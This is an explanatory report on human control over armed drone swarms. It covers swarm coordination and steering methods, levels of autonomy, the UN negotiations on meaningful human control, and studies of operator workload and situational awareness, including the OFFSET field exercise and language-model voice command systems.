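# Human control over armed drone swarms: accidents, escalation and military research

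## Drone swarms and the ways a person can control them

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that exchange information and coordinate their actions towards a common goal. The vehicles can be aircraft, boats, ground robots or a mixture, and armed forces want them for tasks such as searching a large area, surrounding a warship or overwhelming an air defence system. Because the vehicles coordinate among themselves, one person, the *operator*, can give the swarm its tasks and supervise it without steering each machine. A single vehicle or sensor in the swarm is a *node*. Swarms differ in how much the operator decides and how much the software decides, and this is often hard to establish from outside.

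On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, American troops launched four first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally flies by watching the picture from an onboard camera. One drone led, and the other three struck three inflatable tanks almost simultaneously. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for trying out ways of fighting with and against AI. Officials described the test as the first swarm attack with live explosives on American soil, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026).

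Accounts differ on who chose the targets. In the Pentagon's video, a narrator said the leader drone would "identify what needs to be hit" and the followers would then attack. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. In its own announcement, Auterion (2026) said the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal effects, while the software handled navigation, formation, deconfliction (keeping the drones out of one another's way) and terminal guidance (the last stretch of steering onto the target).

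Both versions can be true if "identify" means only that the leader's software located the tanks the operator had already picked. They conflict if the leader searched the range for anything that looked like a tank. An image from an earlier exercise, which Rozouvan published in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, fits the company's version: an operator marked vehicles on a screen, and the drones then engaged them independently. But Auterion sells the software, and the defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop did not specify whether or how the drones used AI. The three hits don't settle the question, because either arrangement could have produced them against a column of inflatable tanks.

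### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Drones form a swarm when they coordinate with one another. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a paper for a European network of arms control institutes, uses a definition from robotics: "a large group of locally interacting individuals with common goals". Many drones attacking at the same time are not necessarily a swarm. If ten pilots each fly one drone at the same convoy, the attack is a salvo. If the defenders shoot down one drone, the other nine continue towards their own targets until a pilot hears of the loss and changes course. In a swarm, another drone can take over the lost drone's task without an order.

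The light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang was not a swarm either. Verbruggen (2021) pointed out in *Drone swarms* that its drones flew a stored pattern and did not interact. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called reported "swarm attacks" on a Russian airbase and on Saudi oil fields a "proto-swarm" at best, because the drones did not communicate with each other.

The border is still unclear, because one application can now command many drones at once without the drones communicating with each other. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, the British defence institute RUSI preferred the label "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for most current technology. The Florida test is a borderline case. Its drones shared a communication system and a common task, which is enough for the Pentagon to call them a swarm, but many swarm roboticists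 would class a leader with three followers as an ordinary multi-robot system. In military policy debates, "swarm" has the wider sense, which includes the Florida test.

### Four ways to organise a swarm

Verbruggen distinguishes four structures, two with a central planner and two without. It helps to imagine each one doing the same job, in which a handful of drones must divide three tanks among themselves.

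Under *centralised control*, one leader divides the work and instructs every drone, for example by assigning one drone the left tank and another the middle one. Such a swarm finds a good-enough solution quickly, and people can plan its behaviour in advance. But the leader has to do a lot of computing, its commands spread slowly, and the swarm is vulnerable to its loss. If the defenders destroy the leader before it has assigned the targets, the other drones will have no targets unless a designer gave them a fallback.

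*Hierarchical coordination* puts layers between the leader and the nodes. This would be pointless with four drones, but with forty, the leader could assign one tank to each of three sub-leaders and let each sub-leader choose among its own dozen drones. Each planner has fewer nodes to consider, but the layers add delay because reports have to pass up through them and orders have to come back down.

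A swarm that uses *coordination by consensus* has no leader. The drones decide together how to divide the work, for instance by a vote or an auction. In an auction, each drone could broadcast how long it would need to reach each tank, and the drone with the shortest time would take that tank. If a drone is lost, the others run the auction again. Humans cannot easily follow the many local exchanges that lead to agreement, so the operator has trouble telling how close the swarm is to a decision.

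In *emergent coordination*, each node reacts to the nodes around it by a simple rule, such as flying to the nearest tank that no neighbour is approaching. Together, these reactions divide the targets among the nodes without a plan or a vote. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that nobody programmed into any one node.

The two leaderless designs scale easily, need little bandwidth, have no single point of failure, and achieve complicated results with simple machines. They can also produce new solutions to a task. But each drone acts on local information, so two drones on opposite sides of a hill may both dive at the same tank because neither has data about the other. Verbruggen observes that this is an awkward trade-off for a military buyer, since the swarms that best withstand disrupted communications are also less predictable than the centralised ones. Engineers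 choose the design long before a mission, and their choice partly determines what an operator can do later.

### Four ways to steer it

An operator can steer a swarm by choosing among *pre-written behaviours*, which are packages of algorithms that each produce a tactic. An operator might switch a swarm from "search" to "encircle" with a single command. The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on such "playbooks", and Verbruggen expected them to become the most common method on the battlefield. In a test of the US military's Golden Horde programme in December 2020, two weapons carried a playbook from which the software started different behaviours according to the surroundings. The mission failed because a weapon hit the wrong target. Playbooks make a swarm's conduct easier to foresee, but they reflect the designers' intentions and don't cover situations the designers did not imagine.

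The operator can also *change a parameter*, a number in the algorithm that governs how nodes behave towards one another. If the operator raises the minimum distance between drones from ten metres to fifty, each drone only moves away from its neighbours, but the whole group spreads out, covers more ground and leaves wider gaps. Other parameters set the radius of the swarm or the "personality" that influences how a node votes. Because the effects on the group are hard to foresee, engineers mostly set parameters during development and leave few to operators in the field.

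A more intuitive method is to *command a selected node*. For example, the operator flies one drone along a river, and the others follow because they are programmed to stay close to it. The operator can control the selected drone continuously or send it occasional messages. Continuous control requires very short signal delays and constant updates on the state of the swarm.

Finally, the operator can *alter the surroundings*, real or virtual, that the drones respond to. Virtual "pheromones", named after the scent trails of insects, can mark a field as already searched so that drones go elsewhere. A beacon can attract only the drones within its range. A simulated predator on the drones' shared map can drive them away from a village. This method suits novices least because it requires a close understanding of how the swarm will react.

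Much of this steering is indirect. Verbruggen notes that the swarm is an abstraction and that only the nodes physically exist. When an operator moves a beacon or drives a leader node, the group's movement results from how each node responds, not from an order to the swarm as a whole. Programmers develop even the ready-made plays by trial and error, adjusting the algorithms in small steps until the group does what they want. Pressing a button marked "encircle" is therefore less like giving an order to a trained unit than the operator may think.

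### Two levels of autonomy

For a single drone, the question of autonomy concerns one relationship, that between the person and the machine. A swarm adds another. The swarm as a whole has more or less freedom from the operator, and each node has more or less freedom from the rest of the swarm. The two vary independently, as four versions of one attack show:

| | Swarm waits for the operator to decide on each attack | Swarm attacks on its own within limits from the operator |
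|---|---|---|
| **Nodes follow a leader's plan** | The operator picks three tanks; the leader assigns a drone to each | The leader picks tanks inside an approved area and assigns the drones |
| **Nodes follow local rules** | The drones spread out and search by themselves; the operator decides on each tank they find | The drones search and attack by local rules inside an approved area |

The Florida test belongs in the top left cell by Auterion's account, but in the top right if the narrator's words are taken literally. The followers had the same limited freedom from the leader in both versions, so knowing how the drones coordinated is not enough to tell how much the operator decided.

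The distinction also explains how a person can hand over much of the work and keep the decisions that matter most. Nobody can directly control every aircraft in a large team, because the situation changes before one person can choose all the routes, avoid collisions and repair radio links. *GURU* (2026), an engineering paper on a software system for such teams, proposes that the human stop piloting continuously and instead set the mission's intent and constraints, handle exceptions and give authorisation, while the aircraft handle coordination and movement locally. In this arrangement, called *supervisory control*, the supervisor sets goals and limits and steps in when needed. It lets one person oversee more machines with less fatigue, but it causes boredom and lapses of attention, and a supervisor who must suddenly take over needs time to understand the situation. How many drones one person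 can supervise is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

### What counts as human control

*Human control* is the extent to which people can make a swarm's behaviour match the commander's intent, before launch and during the mission. This definition follows Verbruggen, who deliberately chose a broad term. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, and much of it happens before launch, when engineers choose how to organise the swarm, testers find its limits, lawyers review it and a commander restricts where and for how long it may operate.

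Two older American weapons show how people can control a weapon before launch. Commanders of ships with the Aegis air defence system write a set of rules for each mission, and someone must insert a physical key before a missile can launch. Operators of the land-based Patriot system choose from pre-programmed modes. A human is in charge of both systems, but the Aegis rules can reflect what the mission commander intends, while the Patriot modes largely reflect what the designers and testers intended. A swarm with a fixed playbook is more like Patriot in this respect.

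Control is different from legal responsibility. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons is the United Nations forum where states negotiate on the subject. Under its working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), states and individuals remain responsible at all times, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. So a commander can be fully responsible for a swarm they could barely influence. Verbruggen asks whether it is just to place that burden on an operator who struggles to control the weapon. During the United Nations talks of 2026, one delegation argued that states must keep the concept of human control to determine who is liable when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. That is a good reason to want control, but a rule that only names a responsible officer does not change how the swarm behaves.

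An operator who makes the final decision to strike can still lack control. They may have lost track of the situation, or may accept the machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The common "loop" terms describe a person's role in an attack, but not what that person knows or how much time they have to act on it. A person *in the loop* must decide before each attack can go ahead. Janes described this arrangement in its report on an eight-vehicle swarm test in Britain on 28 April 2026: in an operation, AI would control the swarm while humans decided on any lethal force. A person *on the loop* watches a machine that proceeds by itself and can stop it. With the person *out of the loop*, the machine proceeds and nobody can step in. On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons both fit the usual definition of an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon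 that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses nearly the same words.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is meant to fill that gap. Under this standard, a person must have a real and informed part in decisions to use force. Its meaning has been disputed for years. Verbruggen found scholars using the phrase to mean a person's position in the loop, the stages of an attack at which people can intervene, a legal device that keeps humans accountable, and a design principle that preserves moral responsibility. Russia objected that the concept politicised the talks, and the United States called it divisive.

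The experts' group has since adopted another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed measures to go with it. Under the draft of December 2025, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human. States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself. An inspector could check most of these measures on a real swarm, unlike a requirement that control be "meaningful".

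Some military researchers think the whole idea is misguided. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them, and that it will hold armed forces back as robots improve. They would replace control with command, modelled on *mission command*, in which a leader states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to find the means. The criticism is fair against anyone who wants a person to control every drone directly. It is weaker against the experts' draft, whose limits on area, time and targets allow a great deal of delegation. Mission command also depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet a number of its principles.

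A more promising answer is that meaningful control depends on conditions rather than on a person's job title or position in a loop. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms in emergencies, attributes it to working conditions: what operators can see, how the display presents uncertainty, whether they can contest and override the machine, and how their organisation judges their decisions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds conditions on the weapon itself, regarding realistic testing and adequate predictability and reliability in how it identifies, selects and engages targets as essential to meaningful control.

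The dispute over wording is also a legal dispute about whether human control is already part of the law of war or would be a new duty. In the December 2025 draft, the group's chair moved the disputed phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Turkey told the United Nations meeting that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase.

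The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations committee. The Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that wording on human control had been dropped. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the text fell short of the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. In November, the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate for a binding treaty, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. No treaty yet specifies what meaningful human control requires of a swarm's designers.

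### Three hard cases

Suppose an operator draws a box four kilometres wide on a map and authorises attacks on any tank inside it for the next half hour, but never sees an individual tank. Under the experts' draft, this swarm is an autonomous weapon, because merely setting the parameters of a target does not take a system out of that category. The British disarmament organisation Article 36 writes in *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". The operator still has some control, having fixed the kind of target, the place and the period. How much depends on how well the operator can predict what is in the box.

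In an empty desert, approving a category of target such as tanks may give a person almost as much control as picking each tank by hand. The approval gives far less control near a town, particularly if the category includes more than tanks. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to civilian use. It therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

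If each of ten drones in a swarm may attack twice, the operator has approved up to twenty attacks. A cap on the whole group works only if the drones can keep a shared count of their attacks. Ukrainian units already use software from the company Swarmer that lets drones decide among themselves which one attacks first and when. "You set the target and they do the rest," an officer explained in *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*. If "the target" is a single vehicle, the drones decide only the order and timing of the attacks, but if it is a zone, they also decide who or what gets hit.

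An operator who approves every strike is in the loop, even if they cannot see why the swarm proposed it. But they control individual strikes only if their answer would change when a proposal is wrong. If a real tank and a misidentified tractor appear as the same red square on the screen, the operator can halt all attacks or allow all of them, but cannot tell which ones are mistaken. To close this loophole, Article 36 supported treating weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation as autonomous weapons.

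What the operator would need is also under negotiation. The December 2025 draft called for understandable interfaces. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) because it regards users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful control. But the draft omitted an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), and by July a requirement with those four qualities was back in the draft report. Explaining a swarm's proposal is harder than explaining a single drone's, because it may result from an auction among thirty nodes, each with its own partial view. The target could drive away before the operator finished reading an accurate explanation.

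In the last case the radio link has failed, and an operator who was on the loop is now out of it, however the manual classifies the system. During the outage, people control the swarm only through what they built in or ordered earlier: the boundary of the area, the time limit, the kinds of target, and what to do when the signal stops. They still have a fair degree of control over a swarm that must return home after two minutes without a signal, but very little over one that continues to hunt until its batteries run out.

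Under the experts' draft, either a means of timely deactivation or a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself would be enough, so a working link is not required. A swarm that loses contact with its operator can continue to coordinate within its orders if its nodes can still reach each other. If the nodes lose contact with one another, the swarm may split into two, each with its own record of which targets remain.

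The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit anticipated part of this problem when it invited companies to build control software for mixed groups of drones. Its guidance, which Breaking Defense quoted, requires a realistic display of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". For example, a screen that kept showing the drones' last known positions beside a lit "abort" button after contact was lost would lead an operator to assume they could still call off the attack.

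## How many drones one operator can supervise

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure they call *fan-out*. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, described both fan-out and neglect time, and used the latter to measure a robot's autonomy. The usual formula is:

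fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 10 seconds of attention (its interaction time), one operator can handle 13 drones. After attending to the first drone, the operator has just enough time to spend 10 seconds on each of the other 12 before the first needs attention again. Doubling the interaction time to 20 seconds reduces the number to seven, as does halving the neglect time to 60 seconds.

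Neither time depends only on the operator. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, related an operator's free time to the robot's autonomy and the design of the interface, so better software or a clearer screen can let one person supervise more robots. Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead calculated the effort of interaction from how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run.

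The estimate assumes that the drones need attention one after another, so it is too optimistic when a gust of wind or a jammer affects many of them at once. If all 13 drones in the example need help at the same moment, the last one waits two minutes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier work which found that one operator could command eight to twelve robots, depending on several factors. Without software to plan routes and avoid obstacles, operators could supervise only a few drones.

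### One order for many drones, one look for each strike

This limit does not apply when the operator commands the whole group at once. Telling a swarm to search a district may take 20 seconds, whether it has ten drones or a hundred. Taranta and colleagues describe how the operator's effort changes as the number of robots grows. When the robots work independently and the operator commands each one, doubling the number of robots doubles the work. When the operator has to coordinate them by hand, the effort can grow faster than the number of robots. For example, an operator using two vehicles to push a box by its corners has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight. When software divides the work, the effort can stay nearly constant as the group grows.

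If the operator must approve each strike, the number of drones they can supervise is again limited. When a swarm proposes 100 strikes in five minutes, the operator has at most three seconds for each. If examining the image properly takes 15 seconds, they can judge only 20 proposals, and the other 80 wait, lapse or go through unexamined. Adding drones makes this worse because they find more targets, but the operator can't examine them any faster. The operator could approve 20 strikes with one click, but they would then be approving a category of target rather than judging each one.

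A claim that one person can control a hundred drones means little unless the reader knows what that person has to decide. The best-known evidence for this comes from a test in which most of the operator's decisions were about where to send vehicles.

### The OFFSET workload study

In November 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the last field exercise of its swarm programme OFFSET in a mock town at Fort Campbell. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the people who commanded one team's swarm there and concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

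The swarm consisted of ground rovers and small multirotor drones that cost about $750 to $3,900 each, and vehicles that existed only in the software. The commander stood in a room without a view of the operation and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a miniature on a sand table. The commander gave orders called tactics, such as surveying a building, and a program called the dispatcher chose suitable vehicles nearby unless the commander named particular ones. The team wrote mission plans in advance, and the commander started each part of a plan with a signal.

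In the three phases of a typical mission, the vehicles gathered information around the town, located a high-value target and secured it. Printed tags, similar to large barcodes, stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and intelligence. Some tags came with Bluetooth devices that could disable a vehicle or that several vehicles had to approach together.

The two people who took turns as commander were core members of the team that developed the system, and had worked on it since 2017. A chest strap recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks used these data to estimate mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an existing model for visual workload. Every five seconds, the algorithm combined the five values, weighted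 equally, into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

The twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable workload estimates, of which 377, or 3.1 per cent, were in overload (the paper prints 3.2). That is about half an hour in seventeen hours. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams said that workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

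Something other than the number of vehicles usually pushed the commanders over the threshold. The longest spell above it lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and only two test drones had been able to take off. The commander was trying to issue orders through a system that did not respond properly. Later in the same shift, drones began falling out of the sky in high wind just after the commander's display had stopped receiving their positions, and colleagues were pressing for a recall.

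The day before, distinguished visitors had watched the team launch as many of its 91 physical vehicles as it could. That shift produced 127 of the 377 overload readings, including 70 in the 35 minutes when the visitors were there. Vehicles blocked one another over the launch area, and the commander stepped in early to free them instead of waiting for them to clear the area on their own. The highest reading of the exercise, 70.23, came as the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still stuck, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled by the enemy's devices.

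One commander also felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to allocate vehicles and they had to be chosen by hand. In one shift the dispatcher mixed real and virtual drones, and the commander had to pick out only the virtual ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew beside the real ones. Fan-out predicts this, because choosing individual machines turns a group command back into a series of single interactions. The same commander recalled "flying blind" when the team kept sending vehicles even though position data was arriving at least half a minute late.

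The figure of a hundred also needs some care, because most of the shifts with a lone commander at the mock town involved fewer than 95 physical vehicles. On 17 November the team prepared 118, but the network failure kept nearly all of them on the ground, and the hundred or so vehicles that the commander later ran at once were simulated. On the visitors' day the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift, after the team added 30 virtual ones. The largest physical fleet, 140 vehicles on the final day, had two commanders. Virtual vehicles looked the same as real ones on the display but caused less trouble, because they could not block one another and always carried out their orders.

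The workload estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, so the algorithm sometimes estimated a heavy physical workload for a commander who was barely moving. The estimate for visual workload was a fixed average, so it could not reflect the strain of watching a crowded display. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and the team replaced bad readings with random values from a plausible range. The neural networks were trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and the estimates do rise when one would expect. They are better evidence of when workload rose than of exactly how close the commanders came to their limits.

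Adams and colleagues write that the commander was able to "successfully complete" the missions, which meant getting vehicles to find the tags and respond to them. The study measured workload, the orders issued and the number of active and blocked vehicles, but not how well a commander judges whether to kill someone. A drone that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a farmer. Adams and colleagues expect that a system with more recognition errors, or one that displays its confidence in each identification, may increase the workload. An operator who has to approve strikes would need something like live video, but the team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because of poor images, limited bandwidth and lost connections.

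### The people behind the operator

The other OFFSET team, led by Northrop Grumman, reported that one user controlled 174 vehicles at the same exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But Taranta and colleagues, who belonged to that team, also describe the five roles its members had organised themselves into over several years of trials.

A *swarm commander* set the objectives and the plan but did not command the swarm directly. A *swarm operator* turned the plan into orders, kept track of events and reported what the swarm found. A *swarm health engineer* monitored the network and the condition of each machine, and repaired faults remotely. A *field operations officer* ran launches, recovery and safety, helped by *field support* staff who collected vehicles and prepared them for relaunch. According to Taranta and colleagues, each role matched what one person could handle without overload.

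So "one user" refers to the person who sent the orders. Even with only one person per role, 174 vehicles would have come to about 35 per person. Some of these jobs may disappear. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff as the hardware improves, and they attribute part of the operations officer's work to the trials' safety rules and short battery lives. The health engineer is harder to do without. Blocked vehicles and failing networks overloaded the lone commander in the study by Adams and colleagues, whereas Northrop Grumman's team had assigned faults to someone else.

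Adams's team had helpers too. One person looked after the dispatcher, others changed batteries and kept watch for safety, and a team leader told the commander what to do next. But both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, because they had to turn their attention away from the virtual town, understand the request and then find their place again.

Adding a second operator divides the work but means more communication. On the last day, the two commanders split their part of the town. One stayed below the overload threshold throughout and felt that sharing had reduced the workload. The other, whose workload the researchers did not measure, felt that it had increased, partly because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused an event near the boundary between their areas.

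### Losing track of the swarm

*Situational awareness* means that an operator perceives what is happening, understands what it means and can anticipate what will happen next. With a swarm, an operator may do the first without the other two, for example by seeing that six drones have stopped without knowing that jamming stopped them or that the next four are flying into the same area.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, each supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that inspected buildings in a city centre. The pilots used a mixed-reality headset with a three-dimensional sand table. The drones flew by themselves, but the pilots could reroute them or fly one by hand when its satellite positioning failed. Three times in each seven-minute mission, the experimenters froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions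 such as how many drones had stopped and why, and how many were likely to stop within a minute.

| Drones | Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | Reported workload (1 to 10) | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.17 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.83 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.33 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situational awareness. Their figures suggest that the safe limit is below ten, since most of the loss in awareness of the drones' condition occurred between five and ten drones. The study can't establish an exact number, because it tested only six pilots and their scores varied widely. Multiplying the last column by the number of drones gives a total output of about 198 points for five drones, 382 for ten and 482 for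 fifteen. Anyone who judged the operator by total output would therefore have kept adding drones, even as the operator understood less about them.

The pilots worked differently as the number of drones grew. With five, some rerouted individual drones to finish a building sooner. With fifteen, one prioritized safety because there was no attention left for improving the plan, and another thought it best not to pilot by hand and to "just let it go". Relying on the software this way is sensible in a building inspection, where a drone that loses its position can hover. But the operator then learns of problems mostly through the software's alerts, and an armed drone that misidentifies a target with high confidence does not raise one.

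The boredom of supervisory control can also make an operator lose track of the swarm and step in too late, which engineers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The OFFSET study never recorded underload, but it was poorly suited to finding it because its algorithm added the same average amount of visual work even while a commander was waiting for something to happen. In the final shift, the measured commander's workload figure was only about 35 at two moments when there was nothing to do.

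An operator can switch quickly between overload and underload, because a swarm shrinks as drones are shot down or run out of power and grows when reinforcements arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied this with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and afterwards participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two from one clip to the next, or stayed the same size. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

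After a small increase in the number of drones, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier strain remained. Accuracy hardly changed. With changes of eight drones or more, the difference in workload faded, but people made more mistakes after an increase and fewer after a decrease.

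Hunt and colleagues explain the fading as a "shock" that resets the operator's mind, and count it as support for their third hypothesis. But that hypothesis predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, and the data show the opposite. Participants described big increases as stressful, so a shock is possible, but the ratings do not establish a reset. The advice to add drones gradually has better support than the suggestion to use large changes to clear leftover strain. Participants also only monitored the drones and did not command them. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

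One proposed remedy is a system that adapts to the operator's workload. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Adams and colleagues describe, a system estimated the workload of a person supervising one simulated aircraft and adjusted its own autonomy or how it interacted with them, and overall performance improved. Nobody used workload estimates this way at Fort Campbell, and the researchers think a military version would first have to infer what task the commander is doing.

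Displays that change by themselves can also do harm. When a pilot selected a drone, an early version of FleetScape automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the map, then followed the drone. Pilots could take control of the drone faster, but complained that they lost sight of the wider mission. The designers replaced this with a gentler zoom and added a small overhead map and a status board that stayed in place. Pilots liked the result, but Xu and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary screen, so the experiment cannot show how much awareness the sand table preserved.

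### Plays, spoken orders and language models

Pre-written plays reduce how many decisions an operator has to make under pressure. Adams compared the OFFSET commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. One of the commanders found that the prepared mission plans took fairly little effort, but was very anxious at the start because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. The interface offered no real way to change a plan once it was running, so the commander had to issue new orders in response to new threats, which was more demanding.

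A smaller experiment found a similar benefit from ready-made movements. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 participants guided a flock of robots with the help of another robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog. They rated their workload at 9.66 on a 21-point scale when they used ready-made movements, compared with 11.87 when they used remote control. They still had to watch the shape of the flock and decide when to switch commands, which may be why the improvement was modest.

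Spoken orders would leave the operator's eyes free for the map, and the Pentagon has asked for them in its Orchestrator prize challenge, but software can misinterpret them. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using artificial speech in 11 accents. Speech recognition software turned the speech into text, and a small language model then had to identify the action and the drone or team concerned. The model also corrected errors caused by words that sound alike, such as "drone too" for "drone two". With that correction, the system got both the action and the target right in 70 per cent of cases with clean audio and 63 per cent with noise.

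Ameri and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by leaving out the target in some commands and garbling others. No human operators took part, and the synthetic voices were sometimes difficult even for people to understand. The rate of what the researchers call catastrophic failures, in which the system wrongly executes a critical command such as "abort" or "land", was 7.4 per cent with clean audio and 15.3 per cent with noise. The system also had trouble telling "abort" from "suspend". An operator who says "stop what you are doing" might want the drones to hover where they are or to end the mission and go home. The proposed safeguard is to ask for confirmation of every critical command, which prevents some errors but lengthens each interaction and delays an order to stop.

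Language models can also plan the mission. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types a request, such as to check houses for fire, and the system sends out up to five drones and returns the locations and pictures of any incidents. The evidence is from 255 simulated missions without human participants, so any benefit to the operator is still untested.

Tests with people suggest that a language model alone does little to reduce operators' workload. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), operators' average workload score out of 100 was 71.2 when they programmed the mission by hand and 68.5 when they used a language model directly. It fell to 42.8 with a more structured system and to 28.3 when that system also gave feedback. Writing code during a rescue is an unusually demanding baseline, but the small gap between the first two scores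 suggests that most of the reduction came from the system built around the model.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which formal rules fix the order in which tasks may happen, such as rescuing casualties before putting out small fires. A language model proposes steps that obey the rules, a scheduler assigns them to robots, and the operator checks or changes the plan. In one simulated mission at a chemical plant, a single operator supervised 40 robots through 41 tasks in eleven minutes.

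In a study with 18 volunteers, the system cut the average number of interventions by 77 per cent compared with manual planning. The abstract also reports a 49 per cent drop in "physiological stress", but that figure comes from a workload questionnaire. The results section gives an 11.2 per cent drop in stress in its discussion of the body measurements. The operator of the 40 robots still had to make 140 inputs in eleven minutes, about one every five seconds. When the researchers moved to real machines, they used three operators for eight robots.

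Fewer interventions were not always better. Volunteers with professional expertise intervened more often than the others, and their plans scored 9.8, against 9.0 for the others. Designing a system to eliminate every intervention would also remove the human check that caught bad plans. When Chen and colleagues removed that check, the score fell from 9.8 to 5.9.

This is the best available evidence for letting an operator examine a command before the swarm carries it out. A simulation could help by showing where the vehicles would go and where they would get in each other's way. The OFFSET team used a simulator to test and refine its plans before missions, but Adams and colleagues did not compare rehearsed plans with unrehearsed ones. Checking also takes time. In the chemical plant, producing the steps for a task took 18 seconds on average, including the operator's part. A fire will usually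 still be there after that delay, but a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will have moved 250 metres.

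## Lost links and unpredictable group behaviour

After checking an order, the operator still has to get it to the swarm and find out how the swarm responded. A single drone needs one link for this. With a hundred drones, some links work while others fail, and some of the reports that arrive are older than others.

### Why a swarm is harder to reach than one drone

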